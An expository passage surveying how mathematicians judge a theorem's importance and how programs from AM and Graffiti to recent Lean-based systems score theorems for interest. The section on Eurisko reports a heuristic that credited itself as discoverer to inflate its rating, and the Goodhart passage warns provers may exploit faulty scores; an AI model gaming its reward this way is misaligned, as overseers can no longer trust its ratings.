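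A result's importance can also depend on later discoveries. Szemerédi's 1975 proof contained a lemma about approximating very large graphs by simple models, and mathematicians have since found many unexpected uses for it.

Hardy would have objected to making importance depend on time, and his objection is the most serious one. He argued that Shakespeare influenced English far more than the playwright Thomas Otway did, but was the better poet because he wrote better poetry. By the same reasoning, Szemerédi's lemma was important from the first day, and its later uses only revealed this. Hardy's own definition partly answers the objection. He held that a theorem is serious because of the ideas it connects, so even for him seriousness does not lie in a single proof. He could say that these links are timeless, because he believed that mathematicians observe a reality that exists without them.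 But purely logical links exclude nothing, since every theorem implies every other. Hardy wanted links that are natural and illuminating, and whether a link illuminates depends on what people know and are trying to see. The lemma may still have had potential all along, but nobody could use that potential to decide what to prove or read before they had some sign of it.

### Results whose standing changed

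In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon published a formula that recovers a function on the plane from its totals along all straight lines. An X-ray beam gives one such total, the amount absorbed by the tissue along its path. For decades the formula was used mainly by mathematicians, who applied it to differential equations. The physicist Allan Cormack solved the same problem for medical X-rays in papers of 1963 and 1964 without knowing about Radon's. In 1971 doctors first scanned a patient with a machine invented by the engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who used his own reconstruction method. Cormack and Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, and Radon's formula is now standard in the theory of tomography, the making of images of slices through a body. The 1917 proof had not changed and had not led to the scanner, so the formula owes its new standing to a problem that other people made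 important.

Results can lose importance while remaining correct, as lists of invariants did. An invariant is an expression whose value stays the same under certain changes of coordinates. For ax² + bxy + cy², the quantity b² − 4ac is unaffected by any linear change that preserves area. Nineteenth-century mathematicians worked hard to compile complete lists of invariants for particular expressions, and in 1868 Paul Gordan proved that for expressions in two variables a finite list always generates the rest. In 1890 David Hilbert proved the same for any number of variables, by an argument that produced no list. Many mathematicians turned to the general structures he had used, and the lists lost much of their prestige, though Hilbert's theorem was probably not the only cause. The decline wasn't final, since David Mumford built a new geometric theory on Hilbert's work in the 1960s and computers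 have revived the calculations.

Mathematicians can also lose interest in a field for reasons that have little to do with its contents. Thurston began his career in the theory of foliations, which studies ways of dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising students to avoid the field because they thought he was leaving little to prove. Thurston thought that many approachable questions remained. He blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and a system that rewards people for theorems, so that newcomers saw little left to gain. According to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), his story illustrates how mathematicians generally choose problems that assure them of a "contact of minds" with an audience.

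Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory and that nobody probably would for many years. Since the 1970s, encryption systems, including military ones, have relied on large primes. Hardy was among the leading number theorists of his time, but his expertise did not help him foresee this use.

### What a correct proof is worth

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if somebody could translate it into a formal system, and epistemically valuable if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play in mathematical practice. They are arguing against the Standard View, which holds that an ordinary proof has value because such a translation exists, at least in principle.

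Weatherall and Wolfson give two reasons why correctness is not sufficient. The theorem has to be interesting, meaning that mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals. A trivial theorem or one about an isolated structure is not interesting in this sense. The proof also has to help people understand the structures they are studying. Weatherall and Wolfson say that having some distinctive feature, as every proof does, contributes nothing to what mathematicians are trying to do. This answers an argument modelled on the old joke that no number is uninteresting, because the smallest uninteresting number would be interesting for that reason.

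The argument that correctness is not necessary for importance has three parts. First, mathematicians do not have to use any single formal system. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic by methods that go beyond ordinary arithmetic, and logicians value the proof. Second, mathematicians accept new results without formalizing them and almost never use formalization to settle disputes. Third, failed proofs can be very productive. Poincaré's 1895 paper *Analysis Situs* founded algebraic topology but contained many errors. One was the claim that if a certain algebraic test cannot distinguish a three-dimensional space from a sphere, the space must be a sphere. He found a counterexample and replaced the claim with what became the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and its relatives led to four Fields Medals.

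Weatherall and Wolfson raise the best objection themselves. An argument with a serious error isn't a proof, so Poincaré's mistakes show only that failed attempts at proof can be valuable. To refute the Standard View, they would need a proof that everyone accepts as free of error and that nobody could formalize in any system. They concede that they cannot give one and do not think one is possible. They expect that if one did turn up, logicians would devise a system to fit it.

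This concession weakens the claim that correctness is not necessary. The first part of their argument rules out a requirement that proofs fit one particular system, but a defender of the Standard View can ask only that they fit some system. The second part describes mathematical practice as they saw it in 2024, and that practice is changing. Collas reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems and supplied Lean certificates for the arguments. The third part is true and interesting, but it is about arguments that are not proofs. Tao gives a similar case, in which he and Ben Green studied evenly spaced runs of primes using a construction from a paper that had been retracted by its authors over an unrelated error. The claim that correctness is not sufficient is much easier to defend, because it needs only one correct theorem that nobody has reason to want, and such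 theorems are easy to produce.

### Could anyone measure importance?

Importance could still be measurable. Prices depend on buyers, sellers and the date, yet people record them every day. If mathematicians largely agree about which results matter, and their judgments follow regularities, a score could track those judgments even though no proof checker certifies them.

There is some reason to expect regularities in how mathematicians judge importance. Hardy believed that any trained reader would recognise his two model theorems, Euclid's on primes and the irrationality of √2, as first-rate. Tao, who lists 21 senses in which mathematics can be good, observes that mathematics good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics good in others. Szemerédi's theorem, for example, began as a hard problem and led to new techniques, theories and applications. Tao tentatively conjectures that there may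 be a universal notion of quality, which people reach by different routes. Some researchers have written formulas that score theorems, and others have tested how far mathematicians agree and whether models can predict their choices.

Weatherall and Wolfson grant that an AI system might learn to predict what mathematicians will find interesting. They object that mathematicians' interests change over fifty years, while the system's predictions would not. They acknowledge that it could learn from new judgments, but object that it would still produce its theorems for the wrong reasons, outside the social activity in which people build on one another's understanding. That may be a good objection to handing mathematics over to machines, but it is a weaker objection to using a score to decide what to read first.

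One of Collas's objections does apply to the score. A trained ranker optimises a proxy that already exists, while mathematicians value a notion for what they can build on it, which nobody knows at the time of ranking. But this limits human judges too, as Hardy's forecast shows. The fair test is an experiment that compares the score with the judgments experts make at the same moment.

A score that predicts well may stop doing so once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes Tao's plenary lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, in which he said that mathematics was moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance. He warned that AI companies' financial incentives make the use of their tools especially vulnerable to Goodhart's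 law. A prover that optimises a faulty score could produce thousands of correct theorems that score well only because of the fault, whereas a mathematician who misjudges a theorem usually misleads a few colleagues.

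## Formulas and programs that score theorems for interest

An interestingness measure is a computable score used in place of a mathematician's judgment that a result is worth having. Researchers have written them since the 1970s. Each is computed from something a program can look up or count, such as a concept's examples, the length of a proof, or the number of later proofs that use a theorem. Each also has clear counterexamples, which are often more informative about the measure than its successes.

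### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat described AM (Automated Mathematician) in his 1976 Stanford thesis. The program began with about a hundred basic concepts about sets and lists, and worked through an agenda of tasks, always taking the one with the highest rating. Hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb, supplied both the ratings and the new concepts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of heuristics as 243. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), a concept's rating depended on factors such as how many examples it had and its links to concepts that already had high ratings.

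One of AM's heuristics took a function and collected the inputs that gave extreme outputs. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, it collected the numbers with very few. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM later generated the conjectures that every number factors into primes in only one way and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. But the same heuristic also picks out the numbers with exactly three divisors (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on), which are the squares of the primes and don't need a separate theory.

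In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that Lenat's published accounts of AM did not match the program. Lenat had described a large set of uniform rules under a very simple control loop. But some of the published rules relied on vague terms such as "structurally similar", others were mixed into the program's code, and some of the best discoveries seemed to depend on code written specifically to produce them. Other researchers therefore could not rebuild AM or tell how much the ratings had contributed. One rule also raised the priority of any concept the user had recently mentioned, so AM's priorities partly reflected the user's interests.

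Lenat and John Seely Brown offered another explanation in the same year. AM made new concepts by altering short programs in the language Lisp. One of these programs tested whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and that the remainders are equal. Without the check on first items, it tests only whether the lists have the same length, which gave AM the idea of number. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produces something a mathematician recognises. Longer definitions rarely survived such changes, which is why AM eventually ran out of good new concepts. If Lenat and Brown were right, much of AM's success came from the way it generated candidates and not from the score that chose among them. The same could be true of a current system in which a language model proposes the conjectures.

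Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its heuristics as concepts too, so heuristics could create, alter and rate other heuristics. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest rating possible. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a conjecture earned a high rating. He had to move part of the program to a place where the heuristics couldn't change it.

### Tests against stored examples

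Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, produced conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A typical conjecture bounds a quantity that is hard to compute by quantities that are easy to compute. A program can generate such inequalities forever, so Fajtlowicz needed a rule for choosing which to keep. According to Gangloff, the rule was to keep conjectures that earlier ones did not imply. In a later version of the rule, which Fajtlowicz called Dalmatian, the program keeps a bound if it holds for every stored graph and, for at least one of them, is closer to the true value than every bound already on the list.

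For example, let α be the size of the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined by a line. Let n be the number of points, m the number of lines, and d and D the smallest and largest number of lines at any point. The following three upper bounds on α are true for graphs with at least one line.

| Graph | True α | n − 1 | n − d | n − m/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
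| Path with 3 points | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star with 3 arms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Path with 4 points | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

Suppose the program has stored only the first three graphs and already has the bound n − 1. It keeps n − d, which is better for the triangle, and then rejects n − m/D, which never beats n − d on these graphs. This is a bad mistake, because for a path with 100 points α is 50, and the rejected bound gives 50.5 while n − d gives 99. Adding the path with four points corrects it, so the rule depends on someone having stored the right graphs. It still worked well enough to interest mathematicians such as Fan Chung, who proved Graffiti's conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than α.

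Simon Colton's program HR, developed in the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, scored concepts as well as conjectures. A concept's applicability is the share of the stored objects that are examples of it. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so their applicability is 0.4. Perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, have fascinated people since antiquity, but only four of the first 10,000 numbers are perfect, so they score 0.0004. The concept "equal to itself" scores 1 because every number is an example of it.

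HR gives a concept a higher novelty score when fewer other concepts sort the stored objects into the same examples and non-examples. For example, a theory might contain 20 concepts, two of which, "prime" and "has exactly two divisors", pick out the same numbers. The share of concepts with that classification is 2/20, and one natural formula for novelty, 1 minus the share, gives each of them 0.9. An arbitrary concept that picks out 1, 4, 6 and 7 would score 0.95, because no other concept picks out that set.

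HR recorded each concept's history, meaning the earlier concepts that went into its definition. It rated a conjecture connecting two concepts as more surprising the less their histories overlapped. The surprise score was the number of concepts in exactly one of the two histories, divided by the number in at least one. Consider the conjecture that a number n is an even prime exactly when n + n = 4. The first concept comes from multiplication and divisors and the second from addition, so their histories have nothing in common. The conjecture therefore gets the maximum score of 1, even though both concepts just pick out the number 2.

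Colton let the user combine such measures in a weighted sum, which reduces the effect of flaws in any one of them. HR's best-known concept is the refactorable number, which is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 8 is refactorable because it has four divisors. HR also produced the conjecture that every odd refactorable number is a square. The proof is short, since the number of divisors divides an odd number and so must be odd too. Only squares have an odd number of divisors, because the divisors of any other number come in pairs. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990.

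### Long proofs and barely provable statements

Several recent systems each use a single measure that needs no stored examples. One such measure is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) call this ratio deductive compression in *Compression is all you need*. They expect results such as Fermat's Last Theorem to score extremely well, because their statements are short and their proofs are enormous. Gangloff reports that Patel and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio and have tested it against how much a theorem helps to shorten the rest of a library.

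Gangloff gives counterexamples in both directions. Some short statements take pages of routine calculation to prove, whereas Euclid needed only a few lines to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Aksenov and colleagues add a counterexample from logic, the statement that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that, for suitable systems, any proof of this statement within the system has length at least a constant times √k. A trillion can be written in a few symbols, so the statement is short when k is a trillion, but its proof needs something like a million symbols, depending on the constant. There is one such theorem for every k, and hardly anyone is interested in any particular one.

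Ordinary logical formulas cause the same trouble. According to Aksenov and colleagues, computer scientists believe that when no assignment of true and false satisfies a typical long formula, the shortest proof of this is exponentially long. They conclude that such theorems fall outside the mathematics people value. But the ratio gives a high score to any statement of moderate length whose proof is exponentially long, so their argument counts against using the ratio alone.

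The ratio also depends on who wrote the proof. Hardy's theorem about the four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals scores very highly if a Lean user writes out all 9,000 cases, and below 1 if a single command makes the kernel do the calculation. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-written Lean libraries with Mathlib and two other libraries whose contributions people review. The median AI-written proof was 22 to 49 tokens long, compared with 10 to 17 in the others, although the median statement was only about 40% longer. An AI-written library would therefore tend to score higher on the ratio even if it contained the same theorems. But according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), over a third of the proofs by the earliest language-model prover for Lean were shorter than the ones in Mathlib.

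Another measure favours statements that the current prover can barely prove. Minimo, the system in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with only the axioms of a domain and an untrained language model. The model writes conjectures, which are constrained to be well-formed, and then searches for proofs. It uses the difficulty of each conjecture it proves to improve its conjecturing. It also extracts hundreds of true statements from failed searches. Gangloff lists Dong and Ma's STP (2025) as another system that aims for barely provable statements.

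Suppose a prover attempts each statement 32 times. It has nothing to learn from a statement it proves every time, and a statement it never proves may be false, so one it proves twice is about right. This is a sensible way to choose exercises, which is the purpose of these systems, but a poor measure of mathematical interest. Euclid's theorem scores zero because any good prover gets it right, while a dull identity scores high if its clumsy notation happens to confuse the prover. After more training, the prover may find the identity easy, and its score will drop to zero.

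### Compression

Poincaré thought that a fact was worth as much as the thought it saved, and one way to make this precise is to count how much text a theorem saves. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose that a good library of theorems is small but allows many statements to be proved in at most k steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it improves the library.

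This definition gives low scores to the trivial theorems that anyone can produce endlessly. If Fermat's Last Theorem is already in the library, adding the case n = 5 makes the library longer and saves almost no steps. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" saves nothing, because the result is as long as the hundred theorems. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, since it depends on all provable statements. Bengio and Whitammer suggest that it may be enough to look at how, and how often, later proofs use a theorem.

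Gangloff turns this into a formula. Let u be the number of proofs that use a theorem, P the length of its own proof and S the length of its statement. Without the theorem, each of the u proofs would have to include a copy of the argument, at a cost of u × P. With it, the library holds the argument once, along with its statement, at a cost of P + S. The saving is therefore

```
gain = max(u − 1, 0) × P − S
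```

where taking the maximum with 0 ensures that a theorem with no users doesn't lose its whole proof length.

Suppose a lemma has a 40-line proof and 30 other proofs cite it. Writing out the argument each time would take 30 × 40 = 1,200 lines. Proving it once and citing it in one line each time takes about 70. The formula leaves out the citations and subtracts the length of the statement, so for a one-line statement it gives 29 × 40 − 1 = 1,159.

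If the law a + b = b + a has a three-line proof and 10,000 proofs use it, its gain is 9,999 × 3 − 1 = 29,996, about 26 times the lemma's. Hardly any proofs use Fermat's Last Theorem, because few arguments need the fact that those equations have no solutions. If at most one proof cites it, its gain is −1, however long its own proof is.

The high score for commutativity is partly reasonable, because a library without it would be much longer. Fermat's Last Theorem also owes much of its standing to the ideas that mathematicians developed to prove it, and the formula can score those ideas separately if other proofs cite the lemmas that contain them. But the formula doesn't help someone who has just received a thousand new theorems. No other proofs cite them yet, so each theorem's score is the negative of its statement's length, and the formula ranks the shortest first.

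The score also depends on how authors divide up their work. In Asher and Pellegrino's comparison, 61% of the text of one AI-written library, Atlas, belongs to theorems and definitions that other parts of the library use exactly once, compared with 31% for Mathlib. The formula gives every such theorem a negative score, regardless of its content. The AI-written libraries also state more facts inside proofs, where no other proof can cite them. They have 0.81 to 3.22 such facts per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the libraries that people review. Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 per theorem, so this is not only a difference between people and machines.

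Bengio and Whitammer suggest surprise as a second sign of a useful theorem, though not in HR's sense, which compares definitions. A learner who knows the library gains about 10 bits of information when a statement it gave one chance in a thousand turns out to be true. Before anyone has a proof, the best guide is the learner's uncertainty, which is greatest when the odds are even. The odds are even that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is odd, as they are for any other digit that nobody has computed.

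Aksenov and colleagues use compression to explain what separates the mathematics people value from the mass of all valid deductions. They start with the decimal system. Writing 999 with only the symbol 1 takes 999 symbols. Adding names for 10 and 100 reduces this to 27, nine each of 1, 10 and 100. The number of names needed grows only as the logarithm of the numbers they cover. Strings of letters are much harder to shorten, because their order matters and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n over two letters. They prove that names shorten strings in general by at most a constant factor, even if the number of named strings of each length grows like a power of that length.

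They then ask which of the two models Mathlib resembles. For each of its roughly 460,000 elements, they compare the length as written with the length after replacing every name by its definition, down to basic terms. The written length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth, where depth counts the layers of definitions and lemmas below an element. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer and reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ for the longest element. These results fit the model based on numbers and not the one based on strings. They are good evidence that Mathlib is extremely compressible, but weaker evidence about mathematics in general, because Mathlib's contributors deliberately break long arguments into short lemmas. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors' choices partly shape the library.

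They propose a second score, an element's expanded length divided by its written length, and suggest that an AI system could use it to stay in fruitful regions. One Mathlib element proves in 8 tokens that zero is infinitesimal, and it expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ basic terms. Its score is therefore about 4.5 × 10³⁰, though it only adds a trivial special case to concepts that other people built. The score is a better measure of the region around a theorem than of the theorem itself.

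To correct such errors, Aksenov and colleagues suggest adapting PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. In their version, a hypothetical reader moves at random through the library. At each step, the reader either follows a reference from the current theorem to something it uses or jumps to another element, favoring those that score well on the two compression ratios. A theorem's rank is the share of time the reader spends on it. This would give credit to a plain lemma that supports many highly compressed theorems. But if the reader follows references too often, most of the time goes to the axioms, and if the reader jumps too often, the ranking just repeats the ratios. Aksenov and colleagues have not yet systematically compared any of these scores with what people find interesting.

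### Letting a program search for the measure

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to have a program find a good measure of interest instead of writing one by hand. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory step by step. The state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems so far, with an arrow from each item to anything built from it. Each definition comes with a symbolic form, a Python function that tests examples, and lists of known examples and non-examples.

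An action adds something to the graph or tries to settle a conjecture. Nine actions make new definitions. For example, one adds "there is a z such that" to the relation "y equals x times z", which gives "x divides y". Another counts the objects that satisfy a condition, which can turn "x divides y" into the number of divisors of y. A third fixes a value, and fixing the number of divisors at 2 gives the primes. Four more actions make conjectures: that one concept implies another, that two are equivalent, that a concept has no examples, or that its only examples are those in a given finite list. Two others try to prove or disprove a conjecture, using the automatic prover Z3 for number theory and a purpose-built program for finite fields.

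The reward is 1 when an action produces something on a preset list of known mathematics, and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, ranging from the fact that every number divides itself to Goldbach's conjecture. For the finite field with 27 elements, the list has 67 entries. Rewards are rare, so at each step the program relies on an interestingness measure, which assigns a number to an item based on the current graph. The best measure is the one that leads to the highest total reward on average.

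Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for a measure of interest by having the language model GPT-4o-mini write candidates as short Python programs. FERMAT ran each program and recorded its average reward, and the model then wrote new programs based on the best ones. Four separate populations evolved this way for 64 rounds. This process resembles FunSearch, an earlier method. In their version, EvoAbstract, a language model also searches the best programs for useful subroutines every eight rounds and stores them for later programs to use.

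For comparison, they used random choice and several of HR's measures. One of these, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build a concept. They also asked the larger model GPT-4o for 64 measures without evolution. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run, for three starting points.

| Measure | Zero, successor, equality | Basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
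|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR measures, equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution helped a lot from two of the three starting points. From basic arithmetic, the evolved measures led to more than twice as many listed items as the best of the others, but still only about an eighth of the list. Storing subroutines made no clear difference. EvoAbstract was ahead only for basic arithmetic, where its results varied so much between the four runs that the lead means little. The poor result for novelty may be unfair to Colton. Tsoukalas and colleagues print a formula in which the score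 is the share of items with the same classification, so it rises as a classification becomes more common, the opposite of what Colton intended.

The evolved measures rated the concept of equality very highly, which helped at the beginning but then filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. The programs also found few of the listed conjectures. When a run did reach the primes, the graph was often already so large that the run made little further progress with them.

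These results give little direct evidence about new mathematics, because the reward is 0 for any concept that isn't on the list, however important it is. If HR had been running in FERMAT, its refactorable numbers would have received no reward unless the textbook mentioned them.

The indirect argument is more promising. An evolved measure uses general features, such as the balance of examples and non-examples or the variety of steps in a construction, and not the names of known concepts. If such features lead to concepts that people took centuries to settle on, they might also lead to good concepts that nobody has found. This depends on whether new concepts resemble the old ones in those features. The strongest of HR's measures was a preference for short constructions, which suggests that many of the listed concepts lie close to the starting point, while most new concepts in research do not.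 Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran a separate search for each starting point, so the scores in the table do not show that a measure found in one area works in another.

A fairer test would withhold mathematics more recent than the system's training and check whether the system arrives at it. Rediscovery of older work by a language model is harder to interpret. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system that rediscovered a research-level theorem by alternately proposing and proving conjectures. The paper acknowledges that the statements it highlights were relatively natural to conjecture, and the language model may also have read about the theorem during training.

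### Systems that propose conjectures

Systems that propose research conjectures must decide which to keep without a list of right answers. LeanConjecturer (2025) uses the simplest rule Gangloff describes, keeping a statement if it is new and a prover can prove it. Nearly all trivial variants of a known theorem would pass unless the novelty check is strict.

*PatternMiner* (2026) looks for cases that existing theorems leave unexplained. It trains small models on mathematical data, and an AI agent studies which features the models rely on and turns them into conjectures. The agent then searches for examples that meet every known necessary condition for a property but lack it, and for examples that have the property but meet no known sufficient condition. If it finds counterexamples to its own conjecture, it looks for what they have in common and revises the conjecture. In one study this process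 led to inequalities that Francis Murnaghan had already found. An unexplained case is a better reason to pursue a question than a long proof because it shows where current theory falls short, but it can also be an isolated accident.

Moonshine (Chen and Jiang, 2026) generates conjectures and uses language models to judge them. According to Gangloff, it aims for mathematically significant conjectures, and these models, called critic agents, review them for research value. MECA (Long and colleagues, 2026) works similarly. Such critics can consider things that no simple formula covers, such as whether a question is well known, but people cannot inspect their reasons as they can a formula. A critic may also favor conjectures that resemble those in its training data, and if it is the same kind of model as the generator, it may overlook the same things.

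Busbib and Werman's COMPOSE (2026) aims to generate theorems that future papers might state. It gives a language model the network of citations between papers and the network of dependencies between theorems in Mathlib. Busbib and Werman evaluate the generated theorems by comparing them with papers that appeared later. This is close to the fairer test and much harder to pass by remembering a textbook, but it works only in retrospect, because nobody can compare today's conjectures with next year's papers. In Gangloff's account, COMPOSE in effect rates a theorem by how well it fits the direction research is already taking. By that standard, Thurston's conjecture about three-dimensional spaces, which relied on geometry outside the mainstream of topology, would probably have scored badly in the 1970s.

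## Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

Every score described so far began with somebody's idea of what makes a theorem worth having. Gangloff instead used choices mathematicians had already made about which theorems to list among the main results of a file, name or mention in an introduction. These choices indicate what they value. In a preprint of November 2026, he tested whether a program could predict them from the theorem and its proof.

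### Choices, features and AUROC

Gangloff extracted 237,115 hand-written theorems from Mathlib and recorded three ways in which people single theorems out. Contributors often list the main results at the top of a file, and 3,205 theorems appear in such lists. Curators maintain four other lists, including Freek Wiedijk's 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum. The third group is the 1,684 theorems that have a name in the documentation, such as "Fermat's little theorem". The three groups overlap little, and for any two of them, only 3% to 10% of the theorems in at least one group are in both.

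He then computed 15 features of each theorem, all available as soon as it has a proof. Some describe the statement, such as its length, the number of its hypotheses, and how improbable its wording is according to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length compared with the statement's, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on (its dependency height), and how widely it draws on different areas, which he measured by entropy. The entropy is 0 if a proof uses eight results all from algebra, 1 if four come from algebra and four from topology, and 3 if the eight come from eight different areas.

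Proofs run longer in some areas than in others, so he converted each number to a percentile within the theorem's area. He then used logistic regression to find a weight for each feature, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for the chosen theorems and low for the rest. He fitted the weights on four fifths of the files at a time and tested them on the theorems in the remaining fifth.

The test uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a chosen theorem gets a higher score than one nobody chose. Suppose two chosen theorems score 9 and 4, and three others score 7, 3 and 2. The 9 is higher than all three of the other scores and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the chosen theorem scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

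| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature predicts as well as the combination. Later use, which includes the number of proofs that cite a theorem and the compression gain from the previous section, is the worst predictor. Adding it to the 15 features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. One likely reason is that most theorems have hardly any later use. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) reports that 44.8% of the library's theorems have no citations from other declarations and that the median theorem has one. Someone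 judging a new theorem would therefore learn little by waiting for citations.

The weights give a higher score to a theorem whose proof is long relative to its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several areas. Dependency height, which measures the depth of that chain, is a crude version of Hardy's layers of depth. The signs of the weights are more informative than their sizes. For example, dependency height rises and falls almost exactly with the length a proof would have if all the results it depends on were written out, so the data cannot show how much weight each should get.

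### Fifty results to read

Suppose an overseer, the person who sets a prover's work and decides what to do with the results, receives 1,000 verified theorems. Twenty of them matter, and she has time to read 50. That 2% is not far from the share in Mathlib, where contributors mark about 1.4% of theorems as main results. If she picks 50 at random, she will find one of the 20 on average.

Now suppose she reads the 50 with the highest scores, and the score has an AUROC of 0.78. A simple model is that the scores of ordinary results follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of the important ones follow the same curve shifted up by some amount d. The difference between an important score and an ordinary one is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, this gives

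```
AUROC = Φ(d / √2)
```

An AUROC of 0.78 therefore means that d is about 1.09. She needs a cutoff t that exactly 50 results exceed:

```
980 × (1 − Φ(t)) + 20 × (1 − Φ(t − 1.09)) = 50
```

The solution is t ≈ 1.69. About 44 or 45 ordinary results and five or six important ones lie above it.

The score makes her reading more than five times as productive, but she still misses 14 or 15 of the 20 important results because there are so many ordinary ones. An ordinary result has a 22% chance of outscoring any given important one, so on average 216 of the 980 rank ahead of it, whatever the shape of the score distributions. Under the normal model, she would have to read about 145 results to find ten of the 20 and about 580 to find 18. To have 15 on a list of 50, she would need a score with an AUROC of about 0.96. Using the features and the judge together, which gives an AUROC of 0.81, would find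 her about one more important result.

AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but a mathematician with limited time reads only the top of it. Gangloff cites a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn in which research group leaders rated project ideas. GPT-4o predicted which ideas they would find interesting with an AUROC of about 0.67, and a model trained on their ratings reached 0.64. But the trained model was more precise at the top of its ranking, so it would have been the better choice for someone who could consider only a few ideas.

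### What the judge adds

A language-model judge is a language model asked to rate how significant a result is. Gangloff asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to rate each theorem with a digit from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark theorem). He then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which produces a finer score than a single digit. He also replaced the theorems' names with a placeholder, because a name can reveal that a theorem is famous.

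The comparison in the table is slightly unfair to the judge, which was given only the statements. On a subset of about 24,000 theorems, Gangloff also gave it the proofs. It then did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and 0.045 better on the curated lists. A larger judge from another company, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, produced very similar ratings. Newer models might do better, but he did not test any.

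The judge's lead over the features was about the same on every list. If it came from memorizing famous statements, it should have been largest for landmark theorems and smallest for the undergraduate curriculum. The judge also did slightly worse than the features on theorems with names, which are usually well known. Gangloff concludes that the judge's advantage on the lists comes from knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. This is hard to distinguish from memory, since a language model learns the canon from texts that repeat it. Either way, the advantage helps least with a new theorem, which cannot yet belong to any canon.

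The judge and the features make partly different mistakes. Adding the features to the judge that had the proofs raised its AUROC by 0.014 to 0.041, so an overseer would do well to use both.

### Shared taste and personal taste

If mathematicians agreed on nothing, a separate score for each of them would be necessary. To find out how much they share, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to the three groups together, along with a small adjustment for each group. He then dropped the adjustments and calculated how much of each group's signal remained:

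```
share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)
```

For the main results, this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for the named theorems.

These figures are probably slightly too high, because each group helped to set the shared weights. A stricter test is to fit the weights on one group and apply them to another. Weights fitted on the named theorems give an AUROC of 0.706 for main results, which keeps 73% of the signal by the same formula. Weights fitted on the main results keep 87% on the curated lists. The groups still agree a good deal, but their preferences probably differ more than the first calculation suggests.

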